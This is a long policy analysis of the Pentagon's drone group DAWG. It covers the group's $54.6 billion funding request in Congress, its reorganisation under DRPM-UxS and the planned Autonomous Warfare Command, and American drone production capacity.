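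On November 18, Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary who had overseen DAWG since its start, made the Pentagon's case to Senate Republicans at a closed lunch. John Thune, the majority leader, said Feinberg had to "persuade enough Republicans to get to 50". After the day's meetings, Thune still called the outcome an open question and said Republicans might seek Democratic votes instead.

The Senate plan's prospects were no better in the House, where Republicans told Axios it was "dead on arrival" without accompanying spending cuts. Many did not want to add to the national debt in their last days in power. Political Wire's *Republicans Lose Hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026), which relayed the report, noted that the House had 16 days left in session. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican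 chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" but thought a version with around $100 billion for defense had better prospects.

Democrats could not filibuster a reconciliation bill, but they could block an extension of funding for the whole government, which was due to run out on December 11 and would take 60 votes in the Senate to extend. Ron Johnson, who chairs the Senate Budget Committee and would have had to start the reconciliation process, told NBC News that Democrats were threatening a shutdown if Republicans went ahead. Lynch relayed the interview in *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out* and added that a Democrat was due to take over an Ohio seat on December 15, which would cut the Republicans to 52 and leave them able to lose only two votes.

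On December 2, Trump insisted that his $1.5 trillion defense request "cannot be cut!" Three days later his budget director, Russell Vought, said the White House was "not considering reconciliation as the path" for the next year, because that approach was for the two years of Republican control. He said the administration still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*.

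After January 3, Republicans cannot pass a party-line bill, because Democrats will control both chambers. The House's July resolution will also expire with the old Congress. Democrats could use reconciliation for their own priorities, subject to Trump's veto, but they have no obvious reason to use it for an expansion of DAWG that they had no part in designing. The other options are annual appropriations, a supplemental for the war and exceptions in a stopgap law, all of which normally need votes from both parties in the Senate.

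### The annual spending bills

The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill on June 24 by 34 votes to 27, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill includes $1 billion for DAWG, the full discretionary request, and $1.4 billion for JIATF-401. The committee added nothing to cover the mandatory part of DAWG's request.

The committee's best-known criticism, that the reconciliation plan was "risky and uncoordinated", was about missiles. The Pentagon had announced multiyear deals with manufacturers but had requested the money for them in the reconciliation bill, which might never pass. Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt ‘War Department’ renaming* (2026) gives the full passage, while MeriTalk's account applies the phrase to major defense purchases in general.

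The committee found a similar problem with the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon had requested 32 jets in the annual budget and 53 through reconciliation, and had put the full cost of some components in only one of the two requests. The committee calculated that, on current assumptions, the annual money would buy only six jets. DAWG's split could cause the same problem. Its $1 billion has no public breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would pay for complete projects or for the first steps of projects that the $53.6 billion was supposed to finish.

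None of the bills that committees had produced by August relied on reconciliation money. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) called this effectively a $350 billion cut and listed DAWG's $54.6 billion first among the biggest losses. However, the House committee had kept $1 billion of that, so the loss was $53.6 billion.

Senate Republicans went further in November with a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into annual appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary from its Republican majority, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for JIATF-401.

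| Version | Amount for DAWG | Share of $54.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $54.6 billion | 100% |
| House committee bill | $1.0 billion | 1.8% |
| Senate draft, if the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion | $4.0 billion | 7.3% |
| Senate draft, if the $3 billion is the total | $3.0 billion | 5.5% |

The $4 billion reading is more likely. In its explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee describes about $92 billion in additions "above the fiscal 2027 discretionary request" and lists drones among the areas that would receive them. DAWG's discretionary request was $1 billion, so adding $3 billion should bring the total to $4 billion. According to the summary, the money would build more drone work into the base budget, which suggests that it comes from the mandatory request.

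The main reason to doubt that the draft keeps DAWG's original $1 billion is that the draft's total is almost identical to the discretionary request. The committee must have offset the $92 billion in additions with cuts of about the same size, which could include the $1 billion. The two additions account for $5 billion of the $6.2 billion, so the remainder is large enough to include the original $1 billion, but that doesn't prove the draft kept it.

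The summary describes the drone and counter-drone funds as "spread across the military services" but does not name the accounts that would hold them. The Pentagon had asked for a single research line for DAWG. Spreading the money could leave the group with less direct control over the $3 billion than over its own budget. It might also help DAWG's drones keep their funding, because a service that already has money for a drone in its annual budget is more likely to ask for it again.

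The summary lists no conditions on DAWG's share. More generally, the explanatory statement refers to several new budget and reporting requirements meant to give Congress details of the Pentagon's plans sooner.

Four billion dollars would be almost 18 times DAWG's 2026 budget, and 37% of the $10.7 billion a year that the mandatory money would have averaged over five years. But the Senate draft treats drones as a much lower priority than the administration did:

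| Mandatory request | Requested | Moved into the annual bill | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome missile defense | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 6% |

DAWG's request included counter-drone money, so the $2 billion for JIATF-401 could also be counted, but that raises the last figure only to 9%. One likely reason, based on the committee's statement, is that military operations in 2026 exposed how small American munitions stocks were. Missile spending is also easier to justify line by line, because the Pentagon published quantities for many missiles but none for DAWG.

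The draft is a long way from becoming law. Its text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a committee print dated November 15, a working version for members to debate and amend. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Fails 9th Straight Audit* reported that Patty Murray, the Democrat due to chair the committee from January, called the draft "a truly massive windfall for Pete Hegseth's Pentagon". She objected to its size and its lack of limits on Trump's wars. She did not single out drones, but a smaller total would put every addition at risk. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense subcommittee, expects the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion than to the draft's $1.07 trillion.

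### One-time money or annual money?

The argument for one-time money is strongest when Congress passes appropriations late, as it usually does. GAO (2026) found that the Pentagon had to operate under stopgap continuing resolutions in 37 of the last 49 years. In one case, the price of a contract to maintain military facilities more than doubled after a continuing resolution delayed it. Hegseth told Senate appropriators that the routine use of continuing resolutions "degrades our ability to deter our adversaries".

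Money from a reconciliation law already in force does not depend on that year's appropriations. If Congress had passed the $350 billion in the summer, DAWG could have started new projects on October 1. The Space Force, by contrast, had to delay its fiscal 2027 program starts until December, according to Defense One.

Scale is also part of the case. Hegseth told the Army conference that the military would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones within the year and millions later. Reaching those numbers would take a long time if the budget grew by a few billion dollars a year, and Pentagon planners worry that a war could start as early as 2027. Thune argued in November that Democrats probably would not agree to such large sums in the normal process. A large sum up front would also let DAWG expand several factories at once and decide later which designs deserved permanent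 funding.

Supporters of annual funding reply that factories depend on future orders. Suppose a company must spend $100 million on a plant that can build 20,000 drones a year, and the company earns $1,000 on each drone. It needs five years of full orders to recover its investment. A one-time order for 40,000 drones would earn it only $40 million, so it would either decline to build the plant or charge the government another $1,500 per drone. Congress can cut annual funding, so five years of orders aren't guaranteed, but each year's budget usually starts from the last one. Senate appropriators wrote that progress depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" and that one-time cash cannot achieve it alone.

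Annual bills also give Congress more control than reconciliation does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law provided defense money for broad purposes and particular weapons without the usual report tying each sum to a budget line. In the annual process, the House committee cut funding for the Army's new infantry fighting vehicle from about $547 million to $33 million because it judged that most of the money was not needed yet. DAWG's mandatory request would have benefited from the same scrutiny. In June, Representative Rosa DeLauro, the committee's top Democrat, proposed an amendment to put the 2025 law's defense money under the oversight rules for ordinary appropriations. The committee rejected it, 27 to 32.

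The Pentagon has committed money from the 2025 law more slowly than annual funds, according to the Senate committee. This supports the appropriators' case, since passing a law quickly does not necessarily get drones fielded sooner. But annual funding for 2027 was also late, so DAWG began the fiscal year without the steady money that appropriators recommend. Rogers proposed a compromise, with a smaller party-line bill and some of the mandatory items moved into the base budget.

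### What can DAWG spend in the meantime?

The government began fiscal 2027 on a continuing resolution that covers the first 72 days of the fiscal year, through December 11. The House passed it on September 1, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026), and Trump signed it the next day.

If DAWG's $225.9 million for 2026 came from annual appropriations, the stopgap continues it at about $619,000 a day. The starting point would be the full-year defense act that Trump signed on February 3, 2026, which Holland & Knight (2026) described in a report on that winter's legislation. Spread evenly over the year, the money would come to:

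| Stopgap funding through | Days | At the 2026 rate | At the House committee's $1 billion | At $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | 72 | $45 million | $197 million | $789 million |
| March 31, 2027 | 182 | $113 million | $499 million | $1,995 million |
| September 30, 2027 | 365 | $226 million | $1,000 million | $4,000 million |

DAWG could buy about 1,270 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each with the $45 million if it spent the money on nothing else. But it also has to pay for testing, software and staff, and it generally can't use stopgap money to start new projects.

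If the $225.9 million came from the 2025 reconciliation law instead, the stopgap gives DAWG nothing, and the group would have to rely on unspent money. Unspent money could help in either case, but DAWG has not published how much it has. Marks warned in September that a lapse in funding could kill the group's momentum.

Congress had not agreed on another stopgap funding bill by December 3, according to The Rio Times. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected one to last until February or March. The administration suggested an end date of March 31, Trapnell reported, while some Democrats wanted February. Talks on the full-year bills had stalled, but Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, still wanted to pass as many as possible, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

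An exception in the next stopgap could raise DAWG's funding before Congress finishes the full-year bills. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that the White House asked for exceptions to provide $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for two submarine programs. Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts* adds munitions and the Trump-class battleship to the list. Neither article mentions DAWG. Collins was exploring a compromise that would replenish munitions without paying for further attacks on Iran, which would not obviously help DAWG.

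Holland & Knight considers a full-year stopgap "a distinct possibility". Without an exception, that would leave DAWG with at most $226 million in new money for fiscal 2027, or 0.4% of the request.

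## Who controls the group and its money now?

In early December 2026, no single office controlled DAWG. DRPM-UxS, which Hegseth created in June, directed the group's work and funding. Either Hegseth or Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, could overrule its decisions. The group's staff belonged to SOCOM, which was moving them into a new task force. The Pentagon planned to open AUTOWARCOM in October 2027 and make it the main buyer of autonomous technology.

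### Two announcements in April

On April 21, the day the Pentagon presented DAWG's $54.6 billion budget, Southern Command announced its own drone unit. General Francis Donovan, the commander who ordered it, had been DAWG's first director. According to the command's announcement, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the unit would use uncrewed systems against drug cartels and after natural disasters. It would be a customer of DAWG, and the announcement gives it no authority over the group.

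Eight days later, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare was coming, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*. A sub-unified command is a lasting headquarters within a combatant command, such as SOCOM or Southern Command. Inside Government Contracts called it unlikely that Hegseth meant Donovan's unit, because the size of the budget request suggested a body that would serve the whole military, while Donovan's unit seemed to be a regional version of it.

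The Defense Innovation Unit says on its website that Hegseth has already created the sub-unified command. But the body he set up two months after the hearing was an office that manages programs, and by the fall he was planning a full combatant command instead.

### The June 29 memo

Hegseth created that office in a memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). A direct reporting portfolio manager runs related weapons programs from several organizations and reports directly to the deputy secretary, bypassing the usual layers of officials. The Pentagon first used the model for Golden Dome in July 2025. It then applied it to submarines and to a set of Air Force programs that includes the B-21 bomber, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). Golden Dome is probably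 the closest parallel, because its manager also has to combine systems that different services already run.

The memo immediately gave DRPM-UxS "oversight and direction" of all DAWG's missions and funding lines, so the new office can tell DAWG what to work on and how to spend its money. If Congress had approved the full budget request, DRPM-UxS would have directed all of that money.

Hegseth also made DAWG's director "dual-hatted", so Marks, who was still director in September, kept his job at DAWG and gained a place in DRPM-UxS. Hegseth wrote that DAWG's personnel and positions would stay in SOCOM. Staff would therefore keep the same employer while a different office set the priorities.

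Under the memo, DRPM-UxS gives JIATF-401, the counter-drone task force, only "strategic direction", and must do so consistently with a federal statute that the memo cites. The DAWG clause has no such qualification, so the new office appears to have firmer control over DAWG than over the task force.

Marks also no longer directs the working group on whether American industry could make enough small drones, as he did in March. The memo gives that position to the head of DRPM-UxS.

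Military Times lists DIU among the bodies the new office oversees, but the memo puts only DAWG and JIATF-401 under that office. The memo makes DIU the main point of contact between drone companies and the programs that DRPM-UxS manages.

### What DRPM-UxS can decide

The office's powers reach well beyond DAWG, into drone programs that the services had run themselves:

| Area | Main powers | Main limits |
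|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Approve a program's move from one stage to the next; choose which contracting office handles it | Hegseth or Feinberg can give the approval to another official |
| Budgets | Direct changes to drone budgets; oversee how funds move during the year | Feinberg settles disputes; the comptroller handles transfers |
| Testing | Oversee operational tests; decide when a drone is ready for mass production | The services support the decision |
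| Fielding | Halt the fielding of any system | Only as far as the law allows |
| Technical standards | Set common rules for software, connections and safety | Changes to autonomy policy need coordination with the policy office |

The acquisition power has the most direct effect on any single purchase. The official who approves each stage of a weapons program, known as the milestone decision authority, can stop a drone between testing and production. That official is normally a service's acquisition chief or an under secretary for large programs, but for most drones it is now the head of DRPM-UxS. The memo also orders the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to carry out drone purchases as the office directs, within the law.

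DRPM-UxS has the most power over the budget before a request leaves the Pentagon. Suppose it wants DAWG to have $20 million that the Army had planned to spend on ground robots. While the Pentagon is still drafting the budget, the office can direct the Army to change its submission, and if the Army secretary objects, Feinberg decides. Once Congress has appropriated the $20 million for ground robots, the office has to ask the comptroller to move it, and Congress must also approve larger shifts.

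The power to set standards is relevant to the problem that held Replicator back. If DRPM-UxS requires every drone to accept commands in the same format, companies that want Pentagon orders will have to comply, whereas DAWG could only favor products that did. DRPM-UxS must also coordinate standards with managers of programs it does not control, so that its drones can work with theirs.

DRPM-UxS also has two powers that affect what outsiders will learn about DAWG. Its head decides which information about its drones is classified, in consultation with the Pentagon's intelligence office. DRPM-UxS also leads the Pentagon's dealings with Congress on its programs, and other Pentagon offices must coordinate with it before they take part. Marks would now have to coordinate with DRPM-UxS before a hearing like the one in March.

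Hegseth did not give the office control of current major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, or of the Navy's existing medium uncrewed ship. The office has to coordinate with the manager for submarines on underwater vehicles. Its authority over aircraft covers only drone groups 1 to 3, which go up to 1,320 pounds. Large aircraft, including the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, stay with their present managers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The exemption for major programs applies only to "current" ones, so a new one could fall under DRPM-UxS. Hegseth or Feinberg can also add or remove systems whenever they choose.

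The services still advise DRPM-UxS through a board that Feinberg chairs. Its members include the service secretaries, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. The board resembles the committee that Kathleen Hicks used to settle disputes over Replicator.

The office began without a known leader. According to *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*, a Pentagon spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether the office had even an interim director. The Pentagon had still not named one by early August. The vacancy mattered because Hegseth's deadlines run from the director's appointment. The director has 90 days to list every program in the portfolio, with its cost and schedule, and 120 days to propose criteria for starting production. Inside Unmanned Systems expected the list in late September, which would be right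 only if the 90 days had started with the memo.

### Project Agincourt

On September 30, Hegseth announced AUTOWARCOM, a four-star command with "service-like authorities". He wanted it to help develop and buy equipment, which is normally the job of the military services. He also created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for the command.

Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth put two people in charge. Owen West, who had told senators about Drone Dominance in March and was now director of DIU, took leave from that job to handle risk, resources and scale. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who had led development of uncrewed boats and aircraft for a special operations unit, would handle the practical problems of using drones in combat.

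Their method, which Hegseth called "warfighting acquisition", is close to what DAWG was already doing, but commanders in the field would have more say over the money. West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of October 19 that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in bulk and which to drop, MeriTalk reported. Each regional commander could choose a different mix, since the Pacific and Europe need different drones. The letter set no date for the tests to begin.

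The services were reorganizing at the same time. Each would set up its own component of AUTOWARCOM, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). On October 1 the Army ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single acquisition executive for autonomy. The U.S. Navy named Christopher Miller acting manager of its robotics portfolio, which it designed to work alongside DRPM-UxS. These offices could help carry out central decisions, but they also give each service a larger staff with its own ideas about which drones to buy.

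### DAWG joins a task force

DAWG's place inside SOCOM also changed two weeks after Hegseth's announcement. On October 14, Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary of defense for special operations, said at the Army conference in Washington that a new SOCOM task force was absorbing DAWG so that work on autonomy could continue without interruption. He said the task force would support Project Agincourt and might later help form AUTOWARCOM. UA.News relayed these remarks from Breaking Defense.

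Sources give the task force two names. UA.News and Newsroom America's *Hegseth Pushes Autonomy and Defense Investment at AUSA 2026* (2026) call it "Task Force Autonomous Warfare", but both draw on Breaking Defense, so they count as one source. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review calls it "Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare" (JTF-AW). The first name is better supported because it comes from reporting on the official who announced the change. "Joint" may be part of the formal title, since DAWG's staff came from every service.

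Even after DAWG was absorbed, Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for it by name in November, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. In his remarks as relayed, Anderson also did not mention taking the money away from DRPM-UxS. Most likely, DAWG's people and projects moved into the task force while the June memo continued to govern its funds.

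The National Law Review describes a similar division of work, in which DRPM-UxS would handle technology development and early testing, the task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, and the services would make most of the purchases. Under the June memo, however, DRPM-UxS also oversees operational tests. If DRPM-UxS and the task force disagreed over whether a drone had passed, DRPM-UxS would have the stronger claim, because it decides when a drone is ready for mass production. It has no power over how forces use the drone in combat.

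### Who would approve a purchase?

Suppose Indo-Pacific Command needs a long-range attack drone and DAWG wants to buy 1,000 of one model. The chain of command in March and in December would have looked roughly like this:

| Decision | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | Indo-Pacific Command | Indo-Pacific Command |
| Test and recommend a drone | DAWG, inside SOCOM | DAWG's staff in SOCOM's task force |
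| Direct the money | Feinberg | DRPM-UxS, with Feinberg settling disputes |
| Approve production | Probably a service's acquisition official | The head of DRPM-UxS |
| Sign the contract | Probably a service's contracting office | A contracting office that DRPM-UxS selects |

The March column is based mostly on what Donovan told Defense One about Feinberg's control of the money and the services' role in buying. SOCOM's leaders gave a compatible account in April, telling senators that the Pentagon led DAWG and that SOCOM was the only command supplying it with forces, according to an excerpt in Small Wars Journal. So even before the June memo, SOCOM housed the group but did not control its budget.

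That service may have been the Navy. A draft Navy plan would have made a new robotics office responsible for DAWG's acquisitions, according to Particle.news' *Navy Stands Up Unmanned Portfolio Office*. This evidence is thin because the plan was only a draft and Particle.news is an aggregator summarizing a USNI News report.

The services lost the most control between March and December. In March a service's acquisition official could apparently refuse to buy a drone that DAWG recommended, but in December that official had to follow DRPM-UxS or take the dispute to Feinberg. DAWG's director did not have the final say in either month.

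The services could regain some influence if Congress spreads the additional drone money across their accounts, as the Senate's draft would. However, DRPM-UxS could still direct how they use it.

It is unclear who would make the decision in the fourth row. The National Law Review places DRPM-UxS "under Owen West", which suggests that West runs the office as well as Project Agincourt. But Hegseth's announcement, as reported by Vincent and Military Times, gave West only the Agincourt job. Vincent also wrote in December that West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth, but under the June memo the head of DRPM-UxS reports to Feinberg. If West holds both positions, he answers to Feinberg about a purchase and to Hegseth about the new command.

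### What needs Congress?

The president can create AUTOWARCOM without a new law. 10 U.S.C. 161 lets him establish a combatant command as long as he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. Trump did this with U.S. Space Command in 2019. But Congress has to provide the money, and the Senate has to confirm the four-star commander. AUTOWARCOM may also need legislation to prepare its own budget and buy its own equipment, as SOCOM does. UA.News and Vincent both write that AUTOWARCOM requires approval from Congress, but that is true only of these parts.

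Senators proposed a similar command in June, three months before Hegseth did. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill would allow the Pentagon to set up a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). A four-star officer would lead it (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Committee staff said the idea came partly from Ukraine, which created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024.

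| | Senate's RASCOM | Pentagon's AUTOWARCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Optional, if section 917 becomes law | Planned for October 1, 2027 |
| Budget | Its own budget line | SOCOM-style budget powers, which may need a law |
| Buying power | Limited, mainly for commercial drones | Main buyer of autonomous technology |
| Testing | Its own authority to run operational tests | Competitions, exercises and combat |
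| Services | A component and dedicated careers in each | A component and dedicated careers in each |

The main difference is over purchasing. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) describes the Senate version's acquisition powers as "limited", while Hegseth told an October panel that AUTOWARCOM would be the Pentagon's primary purchaser of autonomous technology. Section 917 would therefore give Hegseth much of the structure he wants but less power to buy. It would also allow but not require the command, so he could decline to create it and rely on DRPM-UxS.

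The Air & Space Forces Association opposed the proposal. Its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argued that the new command would greatly complicate the development and purchase of drones. The association promotes the interests of the Air Force and Space Force, which would lose some control, but its concern is reasonable. A service that wanted a drone to fly alongside its crewed jets might have to negotiate with a separate command. A congressional aide told Inside Unmanned Systems that Pentagon officials had long disagreed about whether to create a permanent command or to centralize control only while the technology was young and later return the work to the services.

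Mark Cancian of CSIS raised a different objection to AUTOWARCOM. Combatant commands usually operate forces, so one built around buying equipment would need many new legal powers. According to the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, Cancian prefers the model of the Missile Defense Agency, which has a large budget of its own, develops systems and then hands them to the services. He thought it would be a "very bad idea" for a distant central command to operate everyone's drones, because drone crews have to coordinate closely with the troops around them. West and Strasiser have promised that each theater can build its own mix of systems, which partly answers that concern but doesn't explain why the buyer needs to be a combatant command.

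Even a command that the president created on his own would need funds. Hegseth said DAWG's budget request would help launch AUTOWARCOM. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the start-up money was to come from the reconciliation bill. The White House stopped pursuing that bill in early December.

### The December deadlines

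On November 30, West and Strasiser sent senior Pentagon leaders a one-page schedule, which Vincent obtained. By December 4 they were to send the military guidance on carrying out the plan and direct the services to create careers in robotics. By December 31 they were to consult Congress about the new command's buying powers. The Pentagon's choice for commander was due to reach Trump by January 7. AUTOWARCOM would begin limited operations by October 1, 2027.

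Congress was unlikely to make the process easier. On July 14, the Senate failed to take up its defense policy bill when a procedural vote went 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). House and Senate negotiators were still working on a combined version in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected it to be ready only when the spending bill was, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline*.

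Only the Senate's bill included Section 917. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for AUTOWARCOM in the final act as "tenuous" after signals from Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee. The final text was still unsettled in early December, so the act had not given the new command any powers.

If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could, for example, assign AUTOWARCOM some of the powers that DRPM-UxS already holds. But a secretary can delegate only the authority he has, and a successor could take it back, so the command's powers would be less secure than SOCOM's, which are set in law. The Pentagon would still need the Senate to confirm a commander, and its January 7 deadline for choosing one falls four days after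 Democrats take control of that chamber.

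## Could the Pentagon spend this much well?

The wars in Ukraine and Iran are a good reason to buy many more drones, but they don't explain why DAWG needed $54.6 billion. American companies would struggle to turn that much money into weapons quickly. In the Pentagon's main public test of drone production, most of the winning companies delivered their first orders late. Extra time would ease that problem and the strain on DAWG's small staff, but the Pentagon would still need more money for training and replacement drones once the $54.6 billion ran out.

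### Does the need add up to $54 billion?

Senator Jack Reed said at the Senate Armed Services Committee's March hearing that drones cause more than half of all battlefield casualties in Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian armies each use millions of them. Travis Metz, who has run Drone Dominance since the fall of 2025, forecast Ukraine's output in Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). AviationPros' *US Starts at ‘Basically Zero’ in Building Cheap Military Drones* adds estimates for Russia and China, and a higher figure for Ukraine from its president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

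| Country | Drones | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026 | Metz, July 2026 |
| Ukraine | 10 million drones in 2026 | Zelenskyy, July 2026 |
| Russia | 7.3 million small expendable drones in 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence |
| China | Up to 500,000 a month in a surge | Bloomberg Intelligence, February 2026 |
| United States (Drone Dominance only) | Just under 200,000 ordered in total by February 2027 | Metz, July 2026 |

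These figures are only roughly comparable. The Russian figure comes from an enemy's intelligence service, the Chinese one is an estimate of capacity, and Zelenskyy may have counted types of drone that Metz left out. But even the lowest foreign figure is far above the American one.

Matching Ukraine's 7 million small drones a year would cost the United States $35 billion annually at $5,000 each, the average price in Drone Dominance's first round. The Marine Corps paid the California company Neros only about $2,125 per drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, and at that price the total would be about $15 billion. Its similarity to the $16.85 billion DAWG wanted for purchases is a coincidence, because DAWG is mainly responsible for larger drones and boats, and its money was meant to last for up to five years. A war over Taiwan would also be very different from one along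 a land front, where a drone with a range of 10 kilometers is useful every day.

The war with Iran provides evidence for two other needs, one of which is defense against drones. Reed said at the March hearing that Iranian drone attacks had caused American casualties. In April, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop (2026) that the Pentagon had to learn from Ukraine's use of drones against other drones to protect its own forces. DAWG's $14.4 billion for defense would cover more than 250 sites, an average of at most $58 million each. This part of the request is at least based on a count of sites to protect, but the public budget documents do not give the cost of protecting one.

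The other need is for long-range attack drones. Reed said the campaign against Iran had used hundreds of one-way attack drones in its first several days. Firing 100 LUCAS drones a day for a year, at $35,000 each, would cost about $1.3 billion. A war with China would probably require more drones, and more expensive ones. Still, DAWG's purchasing budget is 13 times that $1.3 billion, and none of the evidence from Ukraine, Iran or China points to a total near $54 billion.

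Hegseth argues in his memo on Project Agincourt that cheap, precise weapons in huge numbers now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles the military relies on, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The project is named after the 1415 battle in which outnumbered English archers beat a heavily armored French army. If Hegseth is right, the Pentagon could pay for some drones by buying fewer expensive weapons. But he said in September that he wanted a "high-low mix" of both, and the same budget request includes $1.84 billion for a new battleship, the Congressional Research Service reports.

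In a June 2025 executive order, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to report which programs would be more cost-effective or more lethal if uncrewed systems replaced them. In March, Reed asked the Pentagon's witnesses whether the department had submitted that report. Such a comparison could help settle the right mix, and it would be a much better basis for a drone budget than the number of drones Ukraine builds.

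### Can American factories make enough?

Drone Dominance is the best public test, because it publishes its orders and deliveries. The first-round winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the program's tracking website (60%). Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection. The Pentagon says it ordered 30,000 drones, and it is unclear why the website lists fewer.

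The companies seem to have been able to deliver, but late. In October, the Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow* (2026) reported that Skycutter, which had won the first competition, was the last of the 11 to deliver. That suggests the other ten had finished by then.

The Pentagon doubled the size of the order for the second round:

| | First round | Second round |
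|---|---|---|
| Test | Fort Benning, February–March 2026 | Fort Carson, August 2026 |
| Longest strike mission | 10 kilometers | 15 kilometers |
| Winning companies | 11 | 10 |
| Total order announced | 30,000 drones | 60,000 drones |
| Neros's order | 2,400 drones | 14,000 drones |

Companies also had to produce more before they could win orders. Each company invited to Fort Carson had about five weeks to deliver 120 drones fitted with weapon payloads, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reported that the largest orders were for 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

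Neros has the best delivery record. It completed its first order in early July, about four months after the competition, averaging roughly 600 drones a month. To deliver 14,000 in six months, it would need to make more than 2,300 a month, on top of its other military orders. Perennial is harder to judge. It took over another company's place in the first round. In August the website showed no deliveries against that order, but Roblin notes that Perennial had supplied many drones to military units under other arrangements.

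The program's goals have slipped. It first aimed to buy 340,000 drones, the Kyiv Independent reported, but Metz now expects about 250,000 by the end of 2027. In March he hoped to bring the price below $2,000 per drone, but in a summer statement the Pentagon gave a target of about $3,000. If the program spends all of its $1.1 billion on 250,000 drones, they will cost an average of $4,400 each, not much less than in the first round.

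Roblin thinks the main cause of the delays is a shortage of parts the military can legally use. China dominates the supply of drone batteries, propellers and brushless electric motors. Ukraine and Russia keep their drones cheap by using Chinese parts, but American makers have to find other suppliers, which usually charge more. The Pentagon recently closed a loophole that had allowed Chinese motors, according to War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026), and in July it revised its supply rules to require more American parts. Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio, told AviationPros that anybody who claims not to depend on China at all is "probably deluding themselves", because a supplier's own suppliers may be Chinese.

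An earlier ban gives some reason for optimism. In 2020 the Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight stacks, the electronics and software that control a drone in the air. War on the Rocks now counts 17 American companies that make flight stacks. But the count relies partly on companies' own statements that they follow the rules, and it doesn't show how many units they can produce. Chinese motors and batteries may take longer to replace, since making them requires factories and raw materials as well as good engineers.

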